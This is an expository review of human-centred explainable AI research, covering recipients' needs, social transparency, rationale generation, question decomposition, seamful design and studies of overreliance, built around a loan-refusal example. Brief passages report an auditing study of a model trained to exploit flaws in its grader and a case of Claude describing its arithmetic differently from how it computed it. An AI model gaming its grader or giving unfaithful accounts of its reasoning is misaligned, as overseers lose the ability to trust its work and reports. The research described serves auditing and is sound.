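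Mathur and Desai (2026), in *Explanations as Dialogues*, want to treat explanation as a conversation. In one of their scenarios, a health app tells Margaret, who is 72, that it has found something she should discuss with her doctor. When she asks what it found, the app lists blood pressure averages and a medication score. The answer is accurate, but it confuses her, and she doesn't mention it at her next appointment. In another, an AI tutor gives a student the same correct explanation three times without detecting that she has misunderstood an earlier step. Mathur and Desai think such systems should explain in stages, invite questions and change their approach when someone is confused.

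This fits Miller's account of how people explain things. The loan applicant could supply her own foil by asking why she can't have the loan when another bank approved her last year on a lower income. But Mathur and Desai offer a research agenda, not results, and they point out a risk. In their third scenario, a travel assistant justifies its suggestion by citing the user's earlier remarks about travelling with a child and preferring outdoor activities. The user is satisfied, but he can't tell whether those remarks influenced the suggestion or only the explanation. A lender could reduce this risk by having its chatbot run the actual scoring program whenever an applicant asks what would happen if she paid off some debt.

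The chatbot would also have to keep a record of each conversation. Otherwise it could give two applicants with the same finances different reasons, and neither they nor a regulator could find out which applicant had been told the truth. A chatbot that only answers questions would be of little use to an applicant who doesn't know that a year is missing from her file, because she has no reason to ask about it.

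## Why did researchers turn from the model to the recipient?

A chatbot can tell the refused applicant what would happen if she paid off some debt, but it is little help to a developer who has to find out why the lender's model treats some applicants badly. Researchers in explainable AI knew early on that different people would need different explanations, but much of what they built suited people like themselves.

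DARPA had other users in mind from the start. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2016) told researchers seeking funding that the programme would cover explainable models, an interface for presenting explanations, and the psychology of explanation. In a progress update of the same name, Gunning (2017) expected users to ask questions such as "Why not something else?" and "How do I correct an error?" So early researchers cared about more than how models worked internally. But DARPA separated the psychology of explanation from model building, and many model builders took little notice of the psychology.

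Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, complained that most AI researchers were designing explanations for themselves. They compared this to "inmates running the asylum", the software designer Alan Cooper's phrase for programmers who design software to suit programmers. They checked the reading list for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. Of the 17 relevant papers, 11 cited no behavioural research on how people explain things, and only one based its method on such research. Of the 14 papers that had something to evaluate, only four had tested it on people. The sample was small, and a low score didn't always mean that a team had ignored users. LIME scored zero for its use of social science, although its developers had run several experiments with people.

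### "Explainable to whom?"

The recipient-focused approach takes its name, often shortened to HCXAI, from *Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020). Ehsan and Riedl argued that every explainable system raises the question "explainable to whom?", and that the answer determines what the system has to explain. An engineer working on a self-driving car needs a different explanation from a passenger riding in it. They also argued that designers should study the relationships and values around a system and examine their own assumptions.

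Their main example was a program that played *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog has to cross a busy road and a river. Sixty people played the game and gave more than 2,000 spoken explanations of their moves. Ehsan and Riedl trained a neural network on these to put the program's moves into words, as if a person had made them. One version of the network received only the part of the screen that the program used. Another received the whole screen, so its explanations could mention logs or cars that had played no part in the program's choice. In many situations, viewers preferred the more detailed explanations.

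Researchers in this area have met every year since 2021 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The first workshop, *Operationalizing Human-Centered Perspectives in Explainable AI* (2021), was meant to produce practical frameworks, design guidelines and ways to evaluate explanations. By the fourth, the organisers were asking whether anyone could realistically open the black box of a large language model. The sixth, at CHI 2026, was about AI agents, which plan several steps ahead and use other software to carry them out. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (HCXAI)*, the abstract for that workshop, acknowledges that even the field's own broader frameworks don't work well for agents, because users need to know what chain of actions an agent could set off and what the risks are.

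### The questions people ask

Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, treated an explanation as the answer to a question. They listed the questions that existing methods could answer, then interviewed 20 IBM designers about what their products' users wanted to know. The original list covered 124 of the 170 questions they collected. Only 37.5% of the products explained individual decisions.

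Liao and Varshney (2022), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, sort the questions into nine categories. For a loan model, these would be:

- how the model works overall
- why it refused this applicant
- why it didn't approve her instead
- what would get her approved
- what could change without altering the result
- what would happen if a particular input changed
- how accurate the model is
- what data it learned from
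- what the lender can do with its output

Feature attributions mainly answer the second question and counterfactuals the fourth. Neither covers accuracy or training data, which the designers' users often asked about.

People also ask the same question for different purposes. Users of one designer's tool for predicting late deliveries wanted to know why a delivery would be late, because they could often solve a small problem with a phone call but could do nothing about a storm. Another designer said that doctors disliked a system that only explained how it had reached a treatment recommendation, because they already knew how to choose treatments and wanted help with everything around that decision. Some doctors also cared more about working without interruption than about any explanation.

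These are designers' accounts of what users want, and all of the designers worked for one company. For a follow-up, *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), the team interviewed users directly, asking nine doctors and research nurses about a system that predicts adverse events in healthcare. They suggest asking people why they would pose a question and what a good answer would look like.

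### How AI training changes the reading of an explanation

Even when two people see the same explanation, they may take different things from it. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 American students on a university AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of programming or AI. The groups were similar in age and level of education. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made exactly the same moves, succeeding in some videos and failing in others, but explained the moves differently:

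- One gave a reason for each move in ordinary language.
- One only announced the move, for example "I will move right".
- One displayed unlabelled numbers. These were the program's estimates of how good each possible move was, and it always chose the move with the highest.

Participants then ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved a second chance. Overall, the robot that gave reasons ranked first. Its odds of receiving a higher rank were 5.5 times those of the robot that announced its moves. That robot's odds were 2.66 times those of the robot with the numbers.

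The groups disagreed about the other two robots. The AI students had about twice the odds of ranking the numbers higher, while the other participants had about twice the odds of ranking the plain announcements higher. The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet rated the robot that displayed them as more intelligent. Many assumed that they could use the numbers to diagnose a fault, even though they couldn't say what the numbers meant. People without AI training took the announcements as a sign that the robot was working steadily, since it did what it said. The numbers impressed some of these participants too, but for the opposite reason. "Because I could not understand" the output, one wrote, "I deemed it to be intelligent."

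Ehsan and colleagues call this faith in numbers unwarranted. That seems right for the people who didn't know what the numbers meant, but a little harsh on the students. They had recently taken exams on this type of program, and a few correctly guessed that the robot picked the highest number. Anyone who knew which number belonged to which move could have predicted the robot's next move, but couldn't have explained why the program gave one move a higher number than another. Participants also gave only their impressions of a video. They never had to repair a robot or decide whether to rely on one, so the experiment doesn't show that the numbers would have led them to act badly.

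It does suggest that developers are poor judges of how their explanations will look to others. If a lender's engineers find a chart of Shapley values reassuring, that may be partly because it contains numbers.

### What different recipients need

Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, argue that explanations should also take account of the recipient's legal position. They discuss decision-makers such as doctors, decision subjects such as patients, and the lawyers who represent either side. Information is legally informative if it tells people about their rights or duties, as when the lender tells the refused applicant that she can ask for a human review. It is legally actionable if someone could use it in a legal dispute. An example is a dated record that her file showed 18 months of credit history.

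Developers and auditors, whom Liao and Varshney include among the main recipients, have other needs again.

| Recipient | What they have to do | What would help | Use for the model's internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused loan applicant | Correct a record, qualify next time or appeal | Her data, the deciding factors, what would change the result, her rights | Little, unless someone translates them |
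| Doctor who uses a diagnostic model | Decide whether to follow it for this patient, and defend that choice later | The findings that counted, the cases in which the model tends to fail, who is liable | Little during a consultation |
| Developer | Find and repair faults | Errors by type of case, the training data, the mechanism behind a fault | Often great |
| Auditor | Check whether the system is lawful and fair | Results for different groups, documentation, permission to run tests | Great when tests reveal a problem but not its cause |
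| Lawyer | Establish what happened and who is responsible | Records of the inputs, the model version and what staff did | Sometimes, with an expert's help |

A recipient's needs also change over time. Liao and Varshney point out that a doctor wants an overview when starting to use a system, and later reasons about a particular patient.

Access alone may not be enough for a lawyer. Mansi and colleagues cite research on American public defenders who tried to challenge forensic software. The defenders could see evaluations of its performance but struggled to understand how its makers had developed it and how others used it. Other research found that standard counterfactual explanations aren't intuitive to judges.

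The recipients' interests can also conflict. A hospital has a reason to buy a system that protects its doctors from lawsuits, but an insurer gains nothing by giving patients the information they need to get a refusal of coverage overturned. If the same explanation has to serve both sides, the organisation that pays for it will probably decide what it contains.

Mansi and colleagues haven't tested whether legal information helps, and for doctors it could backfire. They report that fear of lawsuits already leads doctors to order extra tests and refer more patients elsewhere, with no apparent gain in quality. A warning about liability next to every recommendation might encourage more of this. Mansi and colleagues suggest studying lawsuits to find out which information matters, and also databases of reported harms, because some failures never reach court. For example, the American company Epic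 withdrew a model for predicting sepsis after heavy criticism of its performance, though no lawsuit forced it to.

### People who would rather not know

Beretta and Rinzivillo (2026) argue in *Not All Explanations Are Sought* that recipients often don't want an explanation, though everything above assumes they do. They draw on work by the psychologist Tali Sharot and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who think people weigh whether information will help them act, how it will make them feel, and whether it will help them better understand something they care about.

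People often misjudge all three. The refused applicant might leave the lender's explanation unopened because she expects bad news about her debts or is sure she already knows the reason. A loan officer might skip it because the model is usually right. Other people seek too much explanation. Someone may keep asking why a forecasting program predicts a bad outcome, believing that understanding the forecast will help to prevent that outcome, although nobody can control its causes.

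Beretta and Rinzivillo offer a theory without new data, and it would be hard to refute as it stands. They list one bias that makes people seek too many explanations and another that makes them seek too few, so the theory can account for almost any behaviour after the fact. To test it, researchers would have to predict who will open an explanation before offering one.

The theory does give lenders a reason to track how many people read their explanations. Beretta and Rinzivillo want designers to make explanations that people will seek out. That makes sense for an AI assistant that interrupts its user at every step, but the facts in an applicant's file belong in the refusal letter whether or not she seeks them out.

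### The case against opening the black box

Ehsan and Riedl (2024), in *Explainable AI Reloaded*, go further and question whether researchers should still try to look inside the model. When a relative still at school asked Ehsan whether he could use ChatGPT for his homework, Ehsan tested it by having it summarise a paper that he and Riedl had written. ChatGPT invented the authors' names and gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, an error so plausible that Ehsan almost missed it. Although he is an expert on explainable AI, he had no way to look inside ChatGPT and see why it had made these errors.

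Their argument has four main premises:

1. Many of the most widely used models are closed to inspection.
2. Even if they were open, their internal numbers would mean little to lay users.
3. Facts about those numbers give lay users nothing to act on.
4. What needs explaining is the combination of people and model, because no AI system does its work alone.

They conclude that researchers should judge explanations by their actionability, or what a recipient can do with the information, and should look for explanations outside the model and around its edges.

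The first premise is true of ChatGPT and its main commercial rivals, which run on their makers' servers. But other companies, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, have published the weights of strong language models, so anyone with enough computing power can examine them. A lender that trains its own credit model can also inspect every weight. The company that built a closed model can inspect it too, and could let auditors do the same if a regulator insisted. The premise therefore depends on who has access today, which laws and contracts can change.

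The second claim is plainly true of raw numbers. Patients can't read a blood sample either, but they still benefit when a laboratory analyzes it. Ehsan and Riedl acknowledge that someone would have to turn the numbers into a picture or summary that lay people could follow. They doubt this would work, writing that even if we opened a large language model, "we will not understand what we see". This claim is much stronger because it covers experts as well.

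For the third premise, they ask how knowing what makes neuron 2142 activate would have helped the schoolboy. It wouldn't have, but developers could use facts about a model's internals to build something he could act on, such as a warning that the model is probably guessing.

The fourth premise is the most convincing. When a facial recognition system misclassified women of colour more often than other people, the make-up of its training data explained why, without anyone having to trace the network. A lender's refusal likewise depends on who set the threshold and whether the loan officer felt free to overrule the model. Ehsan and Riedl's proposals for explaining these surroundings include showing users how colleagues dealt with earlier recommendations and where a system's assumptions don't fit the setting in which it is used. The premise shows that looking inside the model is not enough, but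 people may still need to do so, because the model is part of the combination.

Together, the premises make a good case against giving applicants and schoolchildren technical accounts of a neural network, but a weak one against explaining its inner workings to developers and auditors, who have the training and often the access that lay users lack.

### What interpretability research can read

Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how the parts of a neural network produce its outputs, addresses whether experts can understand what they see. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. They built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, made of units that mostly corresponded to recognisable concepts, and mapped how those units influenced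 one another. Then they tested the map by altering the matching activity in the original model.

When the researchers asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then arrived at Austin. When they replaced the Texas activity with activity for California, it answered Sacramento. They also found a mechanism related to invented facts. By default, the model tended to say it didn't know, but recognising a familiar name switched this tendency off. If the name was familiar but the model knew little else about it, it could make up an answer. ChatGPT is a different model, but its invented authors may have had a similar cause.

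The method gave the team a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of work. The stand-in also left out part of what the original model did. An application with several months of bank statements would have been far too long for the method.

Partial knowledge of a model's internals can still help developers. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) had language models screen job applications and added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between races or sexes. In models with public weights, Karvonen and Marks found the internal activity associated with race and sex and neutralised it, which usually brought the difference below 1%. They didn't need a complete account of how the models reached any decision to do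 this, but without one they couldn't have told a particular candidate why a model had rejected her.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that graded its answers, then asked four teams of auditors to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one that could only query the model failed. The training data may have helped as much as the weights, and one failure is thin evidence, but the result suggests that auditors shouldn't settle for querying a model.

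Even a perfect trace of the lender's model, though, would explain a refusal without justifying it.

### Explanations that are useful but false

Actionability is a flawed measure of explanations because people can act on a false one. Suppose a lender's model marks an applicant down for her postcode, but the rejection letter gives her debt as the reason. She pays off the debt, her score rises enough to make up for the postcode, and she gets the loan. The letter was actionable and she is probably pleased with it, but it hid what may be unlawful discrimination.

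*Combining Human-centred Explainability and Explainable AI* gives a milder example, in which an online shop could explain a suggestion by listing the data behind it, such as earlier purchases, or by describing how the product would work with something the customer already owns. Koch and Fortes Rey think customers would find the second explanation more relevant. But that explanation could be true even if the shop had chosen the product for its profit margin.

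Ehsan and Riedl's *Frogger* program has the same problem, since viewers often liked detailed explanations that could cite factors that had played no part in the program's decisions. Language models can give such explanations without any special training. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one. That explanation would be useful to a child learning arithmetic, but Claude had actually combined a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit.

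Supporters of the human-centred approach have several replies. Liao and Varshney say that how accurate an explanation must be depends on its purpose. An approximate rule may be enough to predict what a model will do, but diagnosing a fault may require the actual chain of causes. They add that developers must check for faulty explanations and be open about their limits, though they admit there is no settled way to do so. Ehsan and Riedl propose breaking a question to a chatbot into smaller, related ones whose answers the user can check more easily. If the chatbot gets those wrong, the user has a reason to distrust the main answer, whatever explanation came with it.

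Another reply comes from the robot experiment, where the third robot's display faithfully showed numbers from the program's decision-making but still led people to credit the robot with abilities it didn't have. So a lender would need to ask some applicants what they think a letter means, as well as running the model to check the letter's claims.

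## What can be explained by looking outside the model?

A loan officer deciding whether to follow the lender's model may learn more from a colleague than from the model's weights. The colleague might know that the credit bureau often loses records, or that the model treats recent immigrants badly. Ehsan and Riedl, who doubt that most users gain much from seeing inside a model, suggest looking also at what people did with a system's earlier outputs, how it responds to related inputs, and where it doesn't fit the setting where it is used.

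### What colleagues did with the recommendation

*Expanding Explainability* (Ehsan, Liao and colleagues, 2021) proposed "social transparency", in which a recommendation comes with a record of who did what with similar recommendations, when and why. These four items came from workshops with 21 people from eight technology companies.

In one example, a seller has to offer a client a price for some software. An AI system recommends $100 and lists the factors it used, such as costs and sales quotas. The seller also sees how many colleagues received a recommendation and how many sold at the recommended price, followed by three past cases. Each case gives a colleague's name, photograph and job title, the date, the colleague's response to the recommendation, the outcome and a comment. In one of them, a director named Jess sold below cost during the pandemic to keep a customer whose budget had shrunk.

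All of this helps the seller judge whether $100 is a sensible offer to this client today, but it doesn't explain how the system arrived at that figure. The system can't determine whether the offer is sensible if it has no information about the pandemic.

Ehsan et al. interviewed 29 people from six companies. Fewer than ten were sellers, and most of the others worked in cybersecurity or health care. Each person named a price after seeing the recommendation and its factors, and again after seeing the colleagues' records.

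| | Before the records | After the records |
|---|---|---|
| Average price | $110.70 | $73.80 |
| Spread of prices (standard deviation) | $57.20 | $15.80 |
| Average confidence, out of 10 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

Of the 29 participants, 26 lowered their price and 24 became more confident. But there was no control group, and nobody knows what the right price was. The researchers had written a steep discount into the records, so the lower prices aren't surprising. It is more interesting that people's prices moved much closer together, which would happen if the records contained useful information, but also if people were simply copying Jess. Ehsan and colleagues call the study formative and don't present it as a test of whether decisions improved.

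Participants cared most about what colleagues had done and why, and less about who had done it or when. Some said they now trusted the system less and themselves more. A security analyst said people were less afraid to act when they knew that even one colleague had made the same choice, because "It distributes the risk." Sharing the risk could encourage staff to overrule a bad recommendation, but it would protect them just as well when they repeat a colleague's mistake.

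Several participants worried about groupthink, and one thought it would do particular harm in hiring. In lending, one form of groupthink corrects itself very slowly. Suppose the first officer to meet an applicant with a foreign credit history refuses her and comments "too risky". The next officer reads this and refuses a similar applicant. After ten refusals, the records look like evidence that such applicants are risky, but the lender has never lent to one and doesn't know whether they would repay. It would help a little if officers formed their own view before opening the records.

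The records also let managers watch their staff. The analyst who liked the shared risk thought the records would be valuable in audits, but warned of "a dark side" in organisations that like surveillance. Most sellers were happy to appear by name, while many people from health care and government services had concerns. Removing names would ease those concerns, but readers would then find it harder to judge whose opinion to trust or whom to call. Writing the comments also takes time. A designer who worked with oncologists said they had so little of it that it was hard to get them to give a system any feedback at all.

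The refused applicant would probably never see any of this, since the comments concern other customers. She benefits only if the records lead an officer to look at her file again, or if a reviewer or court uses them to find out who followed the score and why.

### Reasons a person might have given

*Automated Rationale Generation* (Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues, 2019) calls the *Frogger* network's explanations of a game character's moves "rationales". To collect examples from people, the researchers paused the game for ten seconds after every move while the player explained it aloud. Software transcribed the explanation, and the player could correct the transcript.

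Two versions of the network produced different but sensible explanations for the same move to the right. The explanation from the version with only the area around the frog as input was that there were cars to the left and in front, while with the whole screen as input it was that the move was a way to get closer to the centre and have more time to react. Human players had made all the moves in the experiment, and neither explanation came from checking why the player made this one.

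People liked the generated rationales. In a first study with 128 participants, these did better than rationales picked at random from the players' explanations, a weak baseline, but worse than the best human ones. In a second study with 65 participants, 48 said the whole-screen version gave them more confidence in the character, and 15 chose the other version. They also preferred its style, by 46 to 17, for a robot that had just made a mistake. One participant expected to use the detailed reasons to find the faulty step and "fix a problem within that reasoning", which would waste time if the robot had never reasoned that way.

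Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationales need not reveal the real decision process and give up some accuracy for speed. Their studies measured impressions and preferences, but didn't test whether anyone could predict the character's next move or correct an error.

A lender could train a similar network on the notes its officers wrote when they refused loans. If officers usually wrote "debts too high", the network would often produce that explanation too, even for applicants whom the model refused because of a short credit history. The lender could then break its legal duty to give the real reasons. It would be safer to find the reasons first, by rerunning the model on altered applications, and use the network only to put them into words.

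### Breaking a question into easier ones

Another method is to ask the model more questions. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl, 2022) gives the example of a user who asks what year the band that sang "With or Without You" formed. The model answers 1976. A second program then splits the question in two and puts both parts to the same model, which answers that U2 sang the song and that U2 formed in 1976. These answers are consistent with the first one, so the user has some reason to trust it. If the model had named another band, the user would have a reason to check.

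Xie and colleagues tried this on 676 questions with a model of 220 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model got 85% of the parts right when it had answered the main question correctly, and 64% when it had answered it wrongly.

A wrong answer to part of a question is therefore some evidence that the main answer is wrong, but it is easy to overestimate how much. The model answered 617 of the main questions correctly and only 59 incorrectly. With two parts to each question, those percentages mean that it gave about 184 wrong answers to parts of questions it had got right, and 42 to parts of questions it had got wrong. Since four out of five wrong part-answers came from questions the model had got right, a user who sees one should check the main answer rather than reject it.

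The researchers then asked 50 people to judge whether the model had answered correctly. The model had got half of the 100 questions wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| What people saw | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| Question and answer | 58.2% |
| The same, plus the easier questions without answers | 56.6% |
| The same, plus the easier questions and the model's answers to them | 63.5% |
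| Question, easier questions and their answers, but no main answer | 53.1% |

The gain was about five percentage points. The published figures imply that, even with the extra answers, people still accepted roughly 55% of the model's wrong answers, compared with 67% when they saw only the question and answer.

Even this gain depended on unusually good easier questions, from a program that had received hints about how to split each original question. When 30 other people saw easier questions from three existing programs that split questions automatically, they judged correctly only 53–58% of the time, no better than the first group had done with the answer alone. Ehsan and Riedl later cited the experiment as showing that such questions help people decide when to trust an answer, without mentioning this condition. Current language models can probably split questions much better. But a model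 that has learned something false may repeat it consistently, so its answers would all agree and all be wrong.

The method could suit a lender that uses a language model to read applicants' files and recommend decisions. Before accepting a refusal, the officer could ask the model for the applicant's income, debts and length of credit history, and compare the answers with her documents. If the model's output is "18 months" but she has a loan statement from 30 months ago, the model has left out at least a year of her credit history. This method could help the applicant more directly than the others in this section, because she knows the right answers better than the officer does and could check the model's answers herself if the lender showed them to her.

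But three correct figures wouldn't show that the model refused her because of them. Xie and colleagues cite Tang and colleagues (2021), who found that question-answering systems often answered a main question correctly but got one of its parts wrong. The systems had presumably reached those correct answers some other way. A language model might likewise state her debts correctly but have refused her because of something missing from its answers.

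### Showing people where the model doesn't fit

In *Seamful XAI*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2022) define a seam as a mismatch between what developers assume about the place where people will use their system and what that place is really like. They argue that hiding every seam to make a product easy to use leaves people helpless when it fails. The idea comes from older research on everyday computing. A classic example is a map of weak Wi-Fi spots, which doesn't improve the signal but lets people sit somewhere else.

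In one lending example, a system rejects Ahmed, one of a bank's best customers. The loan officer, Nadia, reads the list of factors behind the rejection and finds nothing odd. But the bank last updated the system in 2020, when applicants could have at most three active loans. New rules in 2021 raised the limit to five, and Ahmed has four. The list is accurate, but it can't show Nadia that the system's limit is out of date. If she knew, she could ask for a manual review.

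The researchers propose a three-step procedure for finding such gaps before they cause harm. Suppose the lender bought its scoring rule from a company that had built it on another country's credit records. Credit bureaus there record rent and phone bills, so almost every adult has a long credit history. In the refused applicant's country, bureaus record only loans and credit cards.

1. **Imagine a breakdown.** The lender's staff ask what could go wrong. One answer is that the rule refuses people who would have repaid.
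2. **Trace the gap behind it.** Staff ask what they could do to *make* this happen, a trick from engineering that frees people from having to defend their own design. They go through six stages, from collecting data to updating the system. One good way to cause the breakdown would be to import a 24-month limit from a country where rent counts. They then write down the expectation and the reality: "We expected a short history to mean little experience of paying bills. Here it may only mean that someone has never borrowed."
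3. **Decide what to reveal.** Staff show users a gap if it helps them act on a recommendation, justify rejecting it, or adapt it to their own purposes. This one qualifies, because an officer could ask the applicant for three years of rent receipts. Staff could leave out a gap that an officer can do nothing about.

Ehsan and colleagues favor fixing the rule over warning people about it where a fix is possible, and some of their participants saw the list of gaps as a list of repairs. But a warning is cheaper than a repair, so a lender could keep the 24-month limit, put a notice on the officer's screen and blame the officer who overlooks it. A gap that staff leave out because it is useless to a loan officer may also be what an auditor is looking for, so the lender would need to keep the full list.

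The researchers tried the procedure with 43 people, including five loan officers. The rest were mostly designers, researchers, data scientists and product managers. In sessions of about an hour, the participants worked on the case of Nadia and Ahmed, came up with 85 gaps and chose to reveal 47 of them. Most of those 47 arose when people used or updated the system, not when developers built it. Every participant found at least one gap, though only one had known of the idea before.

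Participants also found gaps in systems from their own fields. One described a model for planning radiation treatment, trained on North American data. Another said that doctors in South Asia often give larger doses per session because of power cuts and broken machines, a practice that the North American data wouldn't reflect.

This is decent evidence that professionals can follow the procedure with a lot of help. The researchers picked them from 258 volunteers, favouring people who had described their work in detail, then gave them sample breakdowns and gaps and guided them through the session. Nobody then tested whether showing the results to loan officers at work improved their decisions. Participants expected the warnings to reduce overreliance. They might, but an officer could also start to distrust the model where it works well, or eventually stop reading the warnings.

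One participant wanted to know how much each gap mattered, for example whether it affected 35% of decisions or 10%. Brainstorming can't answer that. The lender would have to rerun last year's refusals through the model with every short history raised to 24 months, and count how many became approvals. It could run this test without examining the model's inner workings.

Ehsan and colleagues wrote their warnings for the loan officer and explicitly not for the applicant, but the applicant could use this one at least as well. If the letter told her that the rule came from a country where rent counts towards a credit history, she could send in her rent receipts without waiting for an officer to think of it. The lender has a reason to leave that sentence out, because it would also help her lawyer. In the EU, she might get it under the Consumer Credit Directive, but a lender could try to meet its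 duty to explain the risks by saying only that models sometimes make mistakes.

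## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

A list of factors, a letter with counterfactuals or a warning on the loan officer's screen is useful only if people do better with it than without it. They might make more accurate decisions, show warranted reliance (following a model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong), or judge more soundly whether a decision was fair. Experiments have tested all three, but mostly with people in the loan officer's position rather than the applicant's.

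### How few methods anyone has tested

Researchers have never tried most explanation methods on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI for *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Only 253 had phrases such as "user test" or "human feedback" in their titles or abstracts, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, reported a study with people. Thirteen of the 128 didn't give the number of participants. Many relied on students, even for tools meant for pilots or doctors, and some had only two or three experts. Many asked little more than whether participants found the method explainable.

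The true share is probably higher than 0.7%, because the search terms left out the common phrase "user study". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) found 100 articles with user studies just on systems such as search engines and recommenders. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be only 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which one in five tested their method on users, so most methods remain untested by any of these counts.

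Existing studies often measure something other than reliance. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists 27 studies that measured how useful explanations were, 23 that measured how well people did the task, and two that measured reliance.

### More accurate without better judgement

In early experiments, people made more accurate decisions when an AI system explained its recommendations. But *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually much more accurate than the participants. In one experiment on fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone, the model scored 87%, and people with the model's help scored 75%, so anything that persuaded them to agree with the model more often would have raised their score.

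Suppose loan officers see 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. They accept 60 of the right ones and reject 10 of the wrong ones, so they decide 70 cases correctly. The lender then adds explanations that make them ten percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation. They now accept 68 of the right ones and reject 8 of the wrong ones, so they decide 76 cases correctly. Their accuracy rises by six points, although they are no better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. In general, if agreement rises by the same amount d whether the model is right or wrong, accuracy on a yes-or-no task changes by (2a − 1)d, where a is the model's accuracy.

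Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and kept about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants either judged whether each of 50 reviews of beer or books was positive or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The model got about 84% of the reviews and 65% of the test questions right. One group saw the model's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation. The explanation was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions.

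On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% with the model's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlighted phrases supporting that answer. The results were similar for the other tasks. People helped by the model did better than people or the model alone, but explanations added no detectable benefit, even when a person had chosen the highlighted phrases. When the model was wrong, explaining its answer made people less accurate on beer reviews and test questions but about 5% more accurate on book reviews, perhaps because the model's mistakes there were easier to spot.

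### Why an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing

Most explanations give reasons for only one answer. If a review starts with praise and ends in disappointment, and the model highlights the praise, a reader may not read to the end. In a pilot study, Bansal and colleagues found that highlighting evidence for both answers made people less likely to accept the model's mistakes, but also less accurate overall. In the main experiment, they showed both sides only when the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with those answers less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly.

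*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes other causes. Some people trust a recommendation more just because it comes with an explanation, even a poor one. They may also look for whatever confirms their own view. If they see the model's answer before forming a view, they tend to stay close to that answer.

One remedy is to make people think first. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021), 199 crowd workers looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI helped them, identifying the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some workers saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion.

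When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who were shown the explanation immediately followed the AI 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people whom the design slowed down. The first group answered correctly only 8% of the time in these cases, compared with 27% for the second group and 49% for people who had no AI. Over all meals, however, the two groups with AI were right almost equally often, at 56% and 57%. This implies that the people who were slowed down did somewhat worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%.

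Nobody in this experiment saw suggestions without explanations, so it can't show that the explanations caused the overreliance. The results do give a reason to distrust user surveys, because people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) reports five studies with 731 participants and treats overreliance as a choice about effort. People can do a task themselves, check the AI's answer or just accept it. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected explanations to help only if they made checking much easier than doing the task.

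Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The AI explained its answer by highlighting a path, which went through a wall whenever the answer was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path had no clear effect on overreliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest ones, which were 50 squares by 50. The estimated effect in the largest mazes was 1.74 on the scale of the statistical model, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76. The estimate for medium mazes was 0.92, but the interval included zero.

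Writing out the path through the maze as "left, up, right" reduced overreliance no more than giving no explanation. When the path was highlighted and turned blue after crossing a wall, the 15 people who saw it never accepted a wrong answer. Larger bonuses for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

An explanation in the maze task is unusual because it also proves the answer. If the path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, whatever process produced it. Fok and Weld generalise from this. They argue that explanations help people and AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that people can use them to verify the answer. For this purpose, they think it hardly matters whether an explanation accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

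In 21 of 29 results compiled from earlier experiments, people who received explanations did not outperform the better of the AI alone and people alone. In three others they did, but they also did so without the explanations. In the remaining five, the explanations seemed to cause the improvement, and each let people verify the AI's answer. For example, a passage from a trusted source can show that the answer to a factual question is correct.

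The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already public. One of the five, an experiment with quiz questions, also appears to be one that Bansal and colleagues had counted among those in which people did no better than the AI alone. The theory needs tests in which researchers decide beforehand which explanations people can verify.

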